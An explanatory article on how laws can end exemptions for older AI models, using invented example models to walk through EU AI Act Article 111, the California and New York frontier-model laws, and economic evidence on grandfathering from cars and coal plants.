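# Ending exemptions for older AI models: deadlines, retrofit duties, scale triggers and reassessment

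## What grandfathered status is and how it can end

A product has grandfathered status when it is exempt from a new rule because it was in use before a set date. Legislatures often grant this status, for example to old cars when they tighten emissions limits and to old houses when they tighten building codes. Some AI laws now grant it to AI models.

On 1 March 2028, a developer has two models on sale, Larch 1 and Larch 2. (Both are fictional, and every date, price and user count given for them is invented.) Larch 1 went on sale in June 2027 and Larch 2 in February 2028. A new safety law requires developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, block certain requests and watch for misuse, but it covers only models released on or after 1 January 2028. So Larch 2 has to comply and Larch 1 doesn't, even though customers can buy both from the same web page. If compliance adds $1 to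 the $10 it costs to serve a thousand requests, the developer avoids that extra dollar on Larch 1 and has a reason to keep it running longer than it otherwise would. Economists call this effect new-source bias.

The cut-off date here, 1 January 2028, separates exempt older products from newer ones that must comply. Larch 1 is a legacy model, meaning one released before that date and still in use. Economists call this arrangement vintage-differentiated regulation, which Potts (2007) defines as setting standards mainly by each firm's date of entry into the market, with easier standards for those that entered early.

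Exemption is one form of transition relief, which is any easing of a new rule for those who acted under the old one. Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, divides American practice into relief in time, which postpones the new requirements temporarily or permanently, and relief in money, such as grants, tax breaks or free emissions permits. Congress combined the two for underground storage tanks, giving owners about a decade to upgrade them and setting up a fund for those who couldn't afford the work. Grandfathering is common, but lawmakers don't have to offer it or any other relief. Huber finds that disclosure duties and liability rules usually apply to old and new alike from the start.

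### How long an exemption lasts

Some exemptions never end. The US Environmental Protection Agency sets emissions limits for new lawnmowers but has very little power over those already in use, so, as Huber notes, a buyer can run hers for as long as she can keep it going. The harm is limited because lawnmowers wear out. An AI model doesn't wear out because it is a file of numbers, and a copy stored today will run the same way in ten years on any machine that can load it. A permanent exemption for a model could therefore last indefinitely unless the developer retires the model.

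Other exemptions last until the product changes. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments, strict emissions limits applied to new coal plants, and to existing ones only once their owners modified them. Lawmakers had evidence that many of the old plants were close to retirement. Owners and regulators then fought for decades over what counts as a modification, and the plants kept running. According to Potts, over sixty percent of power plants were still wholly exempt from many of the Act's requirements. Huber argues that the owner controls the trigger and so has both the incentive and the opportunity to avoid it forever. Software has a further problem that coal plants mostly lack, because a developer that adds a safeguard to an old model could lose its exemption if the safeguard counts as a change to the product.

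An exemption can also run until a fixed date. Owners of existing storage tanks had to close them or bring them up to standard by 22 December 1998, even if they had not altered anything. A date leaves less room for dispute than a word like "modification". The EU AI Act's *Article 111* uses both designs. General-purpose AI models (the Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while most older high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

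### Which event fixes a model's status

A cut-off date determines which AI models are exempt only if the law specifies which event must happen before it. There are at least four possibilities: the start of training, the end of training, the first release, and the arrival of each new customer. The table lists a date for each of these events for Larch 2 and shows the model's status under three possible cut-off dates.

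| Event that must come before the cut-off date | Date for Larch 2 | Cut-off 1 July 2027 | Cut-off 1 January 2028 | Cut-off 1 April 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 March 2027 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| End of training | 1 October 2027 | Must comply | Exempt | Exempt |
| First release | 1 February 2028 | Must comply | Must comply | Exempt |
| Each new customer (here, a hospital) | 1 June 2028 | Must comply | Must comply | Must comply for the hospital |

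The column for 1 January 2028 matches the law in the opening example. Larch 2 has to comply only because that law counts from release. If it counted from the start or end of training, it would cover neither of the developer's models. In the bottom row, unlike the others, the exemption attaches to a sale rather than to the model. With a cut-off of 1 April 2028, the developer could keep serving its February customers without the new safeguards but would need them for the hospital. Larch 1 would also lose its exemption for anyone who signed up after the cut-off.

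Lawmakers have already tied duties to the start of training, though not as a cut-off for an exemption. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) describes two American attempts to define frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, put reporting duties on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, at the market price of computing when training began. Developers can usually supply such information early. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), tells them to estimate a model's training compute before the main run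 starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate reaches the Act's threshold for systemic risk. But the start of training has drawbacks as a cut-off, because outsiders can't easily see it and a developer who hears that a rule is coming could begin a run early to avoid it.

Release is much easier to observe, and EU law uses it. The relevant event is placing on the market, which means first making a product available in the Union, whether through an online interface or as a download. A model that a developer has trained but not yet released on the cut-off date gets no exemption.

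For ordinary goods, the EU applies something close to the new-customer rule. The European Commission's *What does it mean 'placing a product on the Union market'?* explains that each item must meet the requirements in force when it first goes on the market. UK government guidance likewise applies the concept of placing on the market to each item rather than to a type of product. A manufacturer therefore can't keep making an old refrigerator design under the old rules. A hosted AI model has no individual units to count, so the nearest equivalent is a new account or contract. For high-risk AI systems, however, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets one unit lawfully on the market before the date exempt every later unit of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption can therefore grow for years as sales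 of the old design rise.

### What a developer can change after release

Developers build a model in stages. Pre-training, a long run over a very large body of data, gives the model its general abilities by setting its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Later training adjusts those weights to make the model follow instructions, specialise in a field or refuse dangerous requests. This often continues after release, which makes the end of training hard to date. Developers also compress models, merge them, and train smaller ones on the outputs of larger ones. The European Commission acknowledges that these practices make it hard to say where one model stops and the next begins, and it treats everything the same developer does from the start of the main pre-training run onward as work on one model. Any law that exempts existing models has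 to decide where to draw this line. A broad definition of a model lets a heavily updated version keep the original's status, whereas a narrow one could turn every small patch into a new product.

What a developer can still do about a model after release also depends on how it was released. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual routes as chatbots, open release of the model itself, and APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. A model offered through a chatbot or an API is hosted, meaning that its weights (the trained parameters) stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can alter it, restrict it or switch it off for everyone. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer can publish a better version but can't change the copies people already have.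 Many models are available in both forms, in which case the developer controls only its own hosted service. The European Parliament and Council use this distinction in their new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without consent. They suggest that providers who keep effective control, for instance through a web interface, should follow up cases of misuse, and they make the corrective measures expected of a provider depend partly on how it released the system.

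The recitals to the same ban list many safeguards, most of which work either through the model's weights or around the model. Cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse both work through the weights. Filters on requests and outputs, limits on who may use the model and how much, and monitoring for abuse leave the weights unchanged. A developer can put a new filter in front of a five-year-old hosted model without retraining it. Changing the weights takes more work and can alter behaviour that customers have built products on. When a model's weights are open, a safeguard around the model exists only if whoever runs the copy installs it. A safeguard in the weights is part of every copy, at least until someone trains it away.

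### Four ways to end an exemption

A fixed compliance deadline, or sunset clause, ends the exemption on a stated date, even if the product and its use have not changed. After that date, the older product must meet the rule or leave the market.

A retrofit duty requires the provider to add safeguards to a product already in use, though the product often doesn't have to meet every requirement that applies to new ones. The duty applies whether or not the owner modifies the product.

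A scale trigger applies the rule to a product, whatever its release date, once its use passes a stated level. A law might set that level in users, customers or requests.

Under periodic reassessment, a regulator reviews the product's status at fixed intervals. A reopener lets the regulator revise a settled approval when a stated event occurs or new evidence appears. In both cases, the exemption ends only if the regulator decides after a review that it should.

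For Larch 1, the deadline might be 1 January 2030. A retrofit duty might require a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, a scale trigger might apply at ten million monthly users, and a regulator might reassess the model every two years and after any serious case of misuse. Lawmakers can combine these measures, and to some extent they must, because a retrofit duty needs a deadline for the work.

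The designs differ most in how much work they leave after the law passes. A deadline needs only enforcement. A scale trigger needs someone to measure scale, and the measure has to be meaningful. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the AI Act already lists a model's number of users among the criteria for deciding whether it poses systemic risk, but that number is one factor among several and not an automatic threshold. Reassessment needs a regulator with enough staff. Huber gives a discouraging example from American hazardous waste law, which let existing facilities operate under relaxed standards until the Environmental Protection Agency ruled on their permits. Thousands of applications piled up, and the relaxed standards lasted for years. The case for reassessment is that knowledge about a model keeps changing after release, and a deadline set years earlier can't be based on what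 is learned later. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their risk assessments and update their safeguards whenever significant new information about a model's capabilities emerges.

The phrase "sunset clause" more often refers to a provision that ends a whole law, or a power granted under one, than to one that ends an exemption. If the safety law in the example expired, both Larch models would be free of it, whereas if only the exemption expired, Larch 1 would have to comply alongside Larch 2. If the legislature does nothing, the rule lapses in the first case but extends to older models in the second, so a developer who wants to keep the exemption has to win a new vote. The AI Act contains an expiry date of the more common kind. The Commission's power to adjust certain details of the Act, including the compute threshold for systemic risk, runs for five years from 1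 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If either objected, the Commission would lose that power, but the deadline for older general-purpose models would not change.

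## How current AI laws treat models already in use

Article 111 of the EU AI Act sorts products that predate the Act into groups, each with its own terms, and one piece of software can belong to several groups. A fictional general-purpose model called Alder, for example, went on sale in the EU in March 2025. Its developer has until 2 August 2027 to meet the rules for general-purpose models. The developer's chatbot, which runs on Alder, had to start marking its text as AI-generated by 2 December 2026. If a recruitment company builds a CV-screening tool on Alder and sells the first copy in November 2027, that tool may never have to meet the rules for high-risk systems.

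The present wording comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament and the Council rewrote the terms for high-risk systems, added those for marking, and left the date for general-purpose models unchanged.

### General-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required anyone who brings a new general-purpose model to the EU market to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the same requirements.

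It therefore matters whether an updated model still counts as the old one. The European Commission's guidelines treat all of a provider's work from the main pre-training run onward as one model, so only a new pre-training run produces a new model. The table applies this rule to Alder.

| What the developer does | When | Still the same model? | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | June to December 2024 | Yes | 2 August 2027 |
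| First release in the EU | March 2025 | Yes | 2 August 2027 |
| Extra training to refuse dangerous requests | September 2025 | Yes | 2 August 2027 |
| Two large updates for reasoning and coding | During 2026 | Yes | 2 August 2027 |
| New pre-training run, sold as Alder 2 | Run starts November 2026, release May 2027 | No | Day of release |

Suppose the original training took 3 × 10^24 operations and the two updates in 2026 took another 4 × 10^24. A customer who uses Alder in December 2026 then gets a model that received more than half its training after the cut-off date, but the developer still has eight months to comply. The developer could even sell the updated version under a new name and keep that deadline, since the Commission looks at the training history.

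Under this reading, the developer has no reason to delay safety training for fear of losing its extra time. The drawback is that the extra time also covers updates that make the model more capable, though the fixed end date limits this to two years at most. The same reading would be much harder to defend if the exemption were permanent. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

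The Commission has softened what the 2027 deadline requires as well. A provider doesn't have to retrain an older model, or make it unlearn material, if it can't undo what it did, if it no longer has some of the information about its training data, or if recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden. It does have to disclose and justify the gap in its copyright policy and its training-data summary. So if Alder's developer collected web pages in 2023 and kept poor records of which ones, it can explain that in August 2027 and keep selling the model. This concession matters most for the copyright and training-data duties, which concern how the developer made the model. It is a much weaker justification for skipping tests for dangerous capabilities, because a provider can run those tests without retraining the model.

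### When another company modifies the model

Companies often take someone else's model and train it further. One could argue that the modified version should get the same extra time to comply as the original. Without it, a small company could face a duty that depends on documentation of the original training run. The company can't write that documentation itself because it had no part in the run, and the original provider doesn't have to hand it over until August 2027.

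Old models would then become valuable as a base for new ones. A well-funded company could take an open-weight model from 2024, train it further with more computing power than the original developer used, and release the result in 2026 as a legacy model.

Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its own training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a general threshold instead. That threshold is 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, as set in the Act, and 10^23 for others, an indicative figure from the Commission's guidelines. A company that becomes a provider this way must document only its own modification.

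A third of Alder's original training compute is 10^24 operations. A medical software company that uses 10^22 operations to teach Alder the vocabulary of radiology stays far below this threshold, so the law doesn't treat its version as a new model. A competitor that uses 2 × 10^24 exceeds it, and because its model first reaches the market in 2026, it gets no extra time on the plain wording of Article 111. The original developer used twice as much compute on its own updates that year but kept the 2027 deadline. The test therefore stops other companies from relying on a model's early release date after large modifications, but lets the original developer continue to do so.

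### High-risk systems

The Act's high-risk rules cover two classes of system. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job or loan applicants. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices, and the rules cover AI that is a product under those laws or a safety component of one. Providers must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and put the system through a conformity assessment before sale.

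A system that is on the market before these rules apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption has no end date for private users. The Act defines "substantial modification", a phrase it uses elsewhere, but it doesn't define a significant change in design. This could lead to disputes like those over American coal plants. A CV-screening tool that runs on a hosted model is a hard case, because the model's developer may replace or retrain the model every few months while the recruitment company changes nothing in its own code. Article 111 leaves open whether the tool's design has then changed.

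The one-unit rule, from recital 39 of the amending regulation, extends the exemption to every later unit of an unchanged design, with no further certification. If the recruitment company sells its tool to one customer in November 2027 and to 5,000 more by 2032 (the figures are invented), all 5,001 customers can have an exempt tool. A rival that launches an equivalent product on 3 December 2027 has to put it through the full procedure and compete with the exempt tool on price. This gives companies a reason to complete at least one sale before the deadline.

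The one-unit rule appears only in the recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law, but a recital can't override an article. Article 111 itself refers to systems that were on the market before the date, which could mean the type or the individual unit. The recital makes the first reading much more likely, so a regulator would have a weak case for the second.

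### How the delay enlarged the exempt stock

The European Union moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The cut-off date for exempting older systems was originally fixed at 2 August 2026. Legislators replaced it with the date the rules start to apply, so any change to the start date now also changes the cut-off.

| | Annex III uses, such as hiring | Annex I products, such as medical devices |
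|---|---|---|
| Original start of the rules | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| New start of the rules | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Delay to the rules | 16 months | 12 months |
| Original cut-off for the exemption | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| New cut-off for the exemption | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Extra time to bring exempt systems to market | 16 months | 24 months |

For Annex I products, the cut-off for exemption was delayed by twice as long as the rules themselves. A medical device with AI in it that first went on sale in January 2027 would have come under the rules that August under the old wording, but under the new wording it stays exempt indefinitely if its design doesn't change. The one-unit rule widens the exemption further, because it also covers all future copies of each design that reaches the market in those extra months.

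The European Parliament and Council's main reason for the delay was that the supporting work was late. They wrote in their recitals that the technical standards for how providers should comply weren't ready, and neither were the national bodies meant to assess and supervise them. They concluded that this had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date would raise costs without good reason. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the Parliament who negotiated the package, said lawmakers were pressing the pause button on the Act and cutting bureaucracy, according to *2 december* (2026), a report in the Swedish business outlet Dagens PS.

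Late standards are a sound reason to start the rules later, but not to keep exempting systems sold during the delay once the standards arrive. The loophole criticism is strongest here. Delaying the rules gives companies time to comply, but moving the cut-off date too means they need not comply at all for anything they sell during the delay. Legislators could have kept the August 2026 cut-off and given systems sold after it a year or two from the start of the rules to catch up. They would presumably reply that providers can't design products to standards that don't exist yet, and that redesigning a certified medical device is expensive, but those reasons support a long deadline better than a permanent exemption.

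Lawmakers could have set a deadline for all older high-risk systems, as they did for the public sector. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The amendment moved the cut-off for Annex III systems but not this deadline, so the gap between the two fell from four years to two years and eight months. If the recruitment company sells its tool to city councils as well as to private employers, it will have to bring at least the councils' version into line by 2030, and may then find it easier to upgrade every customer. This could reduce the number of exempt systems in private use, though nothing obliges a company to upgrade them.

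AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, visas and policing have the latest deadline. Those on the market before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030.

### The marking deadline of December 2026

Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026, the earliest deadline in Article 111, so that they could adapt without disrupting the market.

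Text is the hardest kind of output to mark because it has nowhere to hide a label. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the usual method. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of candidates, and when several would work equally well, a random number decides between them. The watermark replaces that random number with one that depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it and estimate how likely it is that the model wrote the passage. The method can't mark text where only one word is right, as in a sum or much computer code.

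Anthropic says this safeguard has a negligible effect on speed and none on price. It changes how the software picks words without changing the model's weights, so it is among the easiest safeguards to add to an old hosted model. Even so, in mid-August the company expected to need "the coming months" to extend it to models launched before August.

William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note by an Irish law firm, confirmed the day after the deadline that it had passed on schedule. The evidence on whether the large providers met it is mixed. OpenAI switched on its watermark in ChatGPT in November, according to Clubic's *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*, a French report from the day of the deadline that relies on *Le Monde* for this. Clubic also reported that Anthropic was marking the output of every model it had launched since 2 August and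 was still preparing the mark for older ones. If that was accurate on the day of the deadline, Anthropic missed it for the older models. But Clubic's wording closely follows Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page that lists existing models as "in progress", and Clubic may have relied on that page without checking whether it was current.

The two companies also differed in which models and users their marking covered. Article 111 gives the extra time to AI *systems*, and a chatbot can stay on the market for years while the models inside it change. A provider could therefore perhaps have put a new model into an old chatbot in September and left its output unmarked until December. Anthropic instead used the model's launch date and marked its new models from the start, wherever in the world customers used them. OpenAI limited its watermark to people in the EU who use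 ChatGPT or Codex, its coding tool. Businesses that use its models through the API can opt in to marking, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

The API matters because the duty falls on whoever provides the system. A company that sells an app under its own name is responsible for it, even if the app uses another firm's model, according to GeekWeek's Polish report *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* (2026). So a small software company with a writing assistant from 2024 also had to meet the December deadline. If the developer of the model it uses hasn't added a watermark, the company has to mark the text another way or change models to comply.

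Watermarks are harder to detect in short or edited text. In OpenAI's tests, as Clubic reports them, the detector found the watermark in about 95 percent of passages of 400 tokens (roughly three paragraphs) and in about 80 percent of passages half as long. Replacing one word in ten with a synonym cut detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing a quarter of the words cut it to 17 percent. The voluntary code of practice that the main developers signed does not require watermarks in texts below 200 tokens. Few people can check for watermarks, since both companies limit access to their text detectors. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022, was glad that the law had passed but disappointed that the public had no effective detection tools.

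Older models that don't mark their text add to this problem. Anthropic warns that unmarked text may still come from Claude, for example from a model released before marking was available. As long as popular legacy models produce unmarked text, a teacher or an editor can infer even less from a missing mark. Exempting older models from a marking rule therefore makes marking by new models less useful. Text that systems produced before August 2026 will stay unmarked anyway because, according to William Fry, the Commission doesn't ask for retroactive labelling.

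Breaking the marking rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. National authorities do most of the supervision, and they weren't equally ready. Ireland spread the work over 15 authorities, coordinated by a central office. In Sweden, the telecoms regulator's mandate to check the marking ran only to 31 December 2026, four weeks after the deadline, according to Dagens PS. The regulator then merges into a new agency whose published instructions don't mention supervision under the AI Act. Sweden may well fix this, but if it doesn't, nobody would check the marking after the first month, and the deadline would be a weak way to end the exemption.

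### Prohibitions

The EU AI Act's bans apply to older systems too. Article 111 expressly keeps them in force when it exempts older high-risk systems from other duties. For example, since February 2025 the Act has banned using a person's voice or face to infer their emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An older CV-screening tool therefore can't do this to applicants, even if it is exempt from every other duty.

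The two newest bans cover systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. They took effect on 2 December 2026, the same day as the marking deadline. According to William Fry, a general image generator falls under them if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and if the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. Fines go up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. In practice, the bans work much like a retrofit duty, because the provider of an image generator from 2023 has to review its filters again.

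The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, so a provider might argue that it placed its generator on the market in 2023 and has since done nothing that the ban forbids. This argument fits poorly with the ban's aim of having providers correct misuse as it comes to light, and a provider that relied on it would take a large risk for an old product. People who use the system to make such images have no similar argument, because each use is a new act.

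### California and New York

American states have taken a different approach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and does not exempt models for being old. Some of its duties apply when a model is released, and others apply to the company behind it. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, so many older models are excluded because their training used too little computation.

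One duty applies only when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The developer must then publish a transparency report that describes the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. A company that deployed a model in November 2025 and never substantially modifies it does not have to publish a report for it.

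The other duties apply to developers regardless of when their models came out. A large developer must publish a safety framework for its frontier models, follow it and review it every year. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If someone steals the weights of the November 2025 model and people die as a result, the developer must report it just as it would for a new model.

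Under California's law, an older model has no report of its own, but its developer's general commitments still cover it. The developer writes those commitments, so the protection they give depends on the developer. A framework could set lighter safeguards for older models, as long as the company publishes it and follows it. The developer also describes in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. This avoids litigation over a vague phrase, but it lets the company that would have to write the report decide when one is required.

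New York's RAISE Act, which state legislators rewrote to follow California's law closely, applies from 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it ties some reports to a model's release and applies other duties to all of a developer's frontier models. Its deadline for reporting safety incidents is shorter, at 72 hours.

The difference from the EU comes from what each law regulates. Most of the duties in the AI Act attach to a product, so legislators had to decide how to treat products that already existed. A duty to have a safety policy or to report accidents attaches to a company, so it applies from the day the law takes effect, however old the company's models are. Such duties create no exemption for older models, so no end date is needed. The state duties are also lighter, since neither state requires a developer to add a particular safeguard to any model, old or new.

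| Law | Cut-off event | Duties on legacy models or systems | End date of the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | On the EU market before 2 August 2025 | All model duties from the end date, with no retraining in some cases | 2 August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems for private users | First unit on the market before 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | None under the high-risk rules until the design changes significantly | None |
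| EU AI Act, high-risk systems for public authorities | Same as for private users | Full compliance from the end date, or earlier after a significant design change | 2 August 2030 |
| EU AI Act, components of large EU databases | On the market or in service before 2 August 2027 | Full compliance from the end date | 31 December 2030 |
| EU AI Act, marking of synthetic content | System on the market before 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marking | 2 December 2026 |
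| EU AI Act, prohibitions | None | Same as for new systems | No exemption |
| California, SB 53 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model from 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, incident reports and internal-use summaries, but no transparency report | None |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model from 1 January 2027 | Safety framework and incident reports, but no transparency report | None |

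## Arguments for and against ending the exemption

Suppose a company can serve its customers with either of two AI models, A or B. Model A is older, is exempt from a new safety law, and earns $10 million a month after running costs. Model B is new and would earn $12 million, but the law requires it to have safeguards that cost $3 million a month. That leaves $9 million, so the company keeps A.

Both models also harm other people, for instance when criminals use them for fraud. The expected harm, averaged over all possible outcomes, is $4 million a month for A and $1 million for B, which has safeguards. After subtracting the harm, A is worth $6 million a month to society and B is worth $8 million. A law meant to make AI safer has therefore led the company to keep the model that is less valuable to society.

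### How the exemption changes the company's choice

The argument for ending exemptions generalises from this example. A rule that covers only new models makes them more expensive to run and leaves the cost of old ones unchanged. Companies compare what each model earns them, while other people bear most of the harm. So some companies will keep an old model they would otherwise replace, and if the old models are riskier, the public faces the higher risk for longer.

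The strength of this new-source bias depends on the amounts assumed. The table varies only B's earnings before safeguards. All amounts are in millions of dollars a month, and A always earns the company 10 and is worth 6 to society.

| B's earnings before safeguards | B's earnings after safeguards | The company chooses | B's value to society | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | A | 5 | A |
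| 12 | 9 | A | 8 | B |
| 13 | 10 | Either | 9 | B |
| 14 | 11 | B | 10 | B |

The company makes the wrong choice for society only if B would earn between $10 million and $13 million. Below that range, A is the better model, and above it, B earns enough for the company to switch despite the cost.

With B's earnings back at $12 million, the bias also disappears if the safeguards cost less than $2 million a month or if the company has to pay for all the harm. In the second case, it would keep $6 million from A and $8 million from B. Ending the exemption makes A more expensive. If A needed the same $3 million of safeguards, the company would keep only $7 million from it and would move to B.

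### Evidence from cars and coal plants

In 1982, the economist Howard Gruenspecht estimated the size of this effect for cars by studying the American limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides that applied to new cars from 1981. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews this and later research. Owners scrap an old car once a repair would cost more than the car's market value minus its scrap value. Stricter limits make new cars more expensive, so some buyers turn to used ones. Used-car prices rise, and more old cars become worth repairing.

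Gruenspecht used data to estimate how strongly new-car sales and scrapping respond to prices. He combined this with a separate estimate of what the 1981 limits added to the cost of a car to calculate the limits' effect on total emissions. New-car sales fell by 2 to 5 percent over the first five years. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than without the new limits, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxides fell from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide was 4.5 percent below the baseline and hydrocarbons were 15 percent below. He published only a year after the limits took effect, so most of these figures must be forecasts. They suggest that an exemption can make pollution worse for a few years even when the rule works in the long run. He also calculated that paying owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars would have given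 better results than the limits alone.

Coal plants last much longer than cars, so the delay matters more. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) studied American electricity generation from 1969 to 1983 and found that stricter regulation led companies to put off building new plants, raising the age of plants by more than 22 percent. But they mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Stavins suggests this is because coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so an older plant may not have been much dirtier than a newer one. An earlier study by Maloney and Brady (1988) used different data and concluded that the delay had harmed the environment.

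*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) used data on individual states' sulphur dioxide rules and found that the exemption made older boilers less likely to retire. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that exemptions keep old plants open, but mixed evidence on whether they made the air dirtier.

An exemption can also change how heavily a company uses each plant. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from a plant's exhaust, are expensive to run. A 1993 study by Stanton found that in quiet periods, utilities cut output from new plants with scrubbers while running old plants at full capacity. An AI developer that offers both A and B could similarly shift use towards A by making it the default.

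### How much of this applies to AI

The bias depends on recurring costs. A scrubber costs money every day it runs. For an AI model, the recurring costs include computing power for filters, staff who investigate misuse, and revenue lost when customers leave because a filter refused a harmless request. But developers do much of their AI compliance work only once, such as testing a model before release or summarising its training data. Once a developer has paid for that work on B, it has no reason to consider the cost when deciding which model to run next month, although the cost does matter earlier, when it decides whether to release B.

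AI models also tend to improve from one generation to the next much faster than power plants do. If B does the same work at half the running cost, or does work that A can't do at all, the company is in the bottom row of the table and will switch anyway. Hosted models often have short service lives for this reason. So an exemption is probably rarely the reason a developer keeps running an old version of its main chatbot model.

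The bias is likely to be larger for specialised products built on a model. Stavins expects it to grow with the natural life of the product. A CV-screening tool or a medical device can stay in use for many years, and its buyers may care little about having the newest model. The EU AI Act exempts older tools like these until their design changes significantly, so the companies that make them have a reason to leave the design alone, even where an update would make the product safer. Owners of old coal plants had a similar reason to avoid upgrades, and disputes over which modifications would end the exemption made any upgrade risky, which added to the bias.

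It is less clear that older models are riskier for AI than it was for cars. New cars in the 1980s were cleaner than old ones even without the stricter limits. A new AI model without safeguards may be more dangerous than an old one because it is more capable. But an old model's safeguards tend to weaken over time as people find and share ways around them.

A law that exempts old models can be worse than no law, even if it reduces harm. Suppose B would cause $5 million of harm a month without its safeguards. With no law, the company would run B unprotected, and society would get a net benefit of $7 million a month. With a law that exempts A, the company would keep A, and the net benefit would be $6 million. Harm would fall by $1 million, to $4 million, but society would lose more than $1 million by giving up the better product. If the law covered both models, the net benefit would be $8 million.

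### The rush before a cut-off date

An exemption also affects models that aren't out yet. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) points out that a firm may enter a harmful activity earlier than it otherwise would to get exempt status and operate more cheaply later.

If the company releases B shortly before the cut-off date, it saves $3 million for every month that the exemption lasts. Suppose hurrying costs it $12 million in overtime and fixes after release. A four-month exemption would only cover that cost, but a two-year exemption would save $72 million, for a profit of $60 million. Society would get an unprotected B worth $7 million a month instead of a protected one worth $8 million, and B might also have had less testing. This incentive to rush is a reason to keep exemptions short, even for someone who thinks existing models deserve one.

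A rush to release systems before the deadline would be hard to prove from release dates, because competition already pushes AI developers to release quickly. The incentive to rush is clearest for the EU's high-risk systems, where a single sale before the deadline can exempt every later copy.

A legislature can reduce the rush to release models before the cut-off by choosing a date that has already passed when it announces the rule. But if legislatures do this regularly, developers will learn to expect it and may release early whenever they think a rule is coming. An earlier date also catches developers who were about to release a model in good faith and had no warning.

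### The cost of changing a finished product

The best economic argument for exemptions is that changing something that already works fairly well can be wasteful. Shavell gives the example of a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, as the law then required. A better and cheaper scrubber is now available, and a new factory should install it. The old factory would have to pay the full price of the new scrubber, but society would gain only the improvement over the old one.

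He gives a numerical example. A company already owns a safety device that keeps the risk of an accident at 7 percent, and it could buy a replacement for $20,000 that lowers the risk to 5 percent. If an accident would cause $700,000 of harm, the expected harm is $49,000 with the old device and $35,000 with the new one. Adding the $20,000 price brings the total cost to society of replacing the device to $55,000, so the company should keep the old one.

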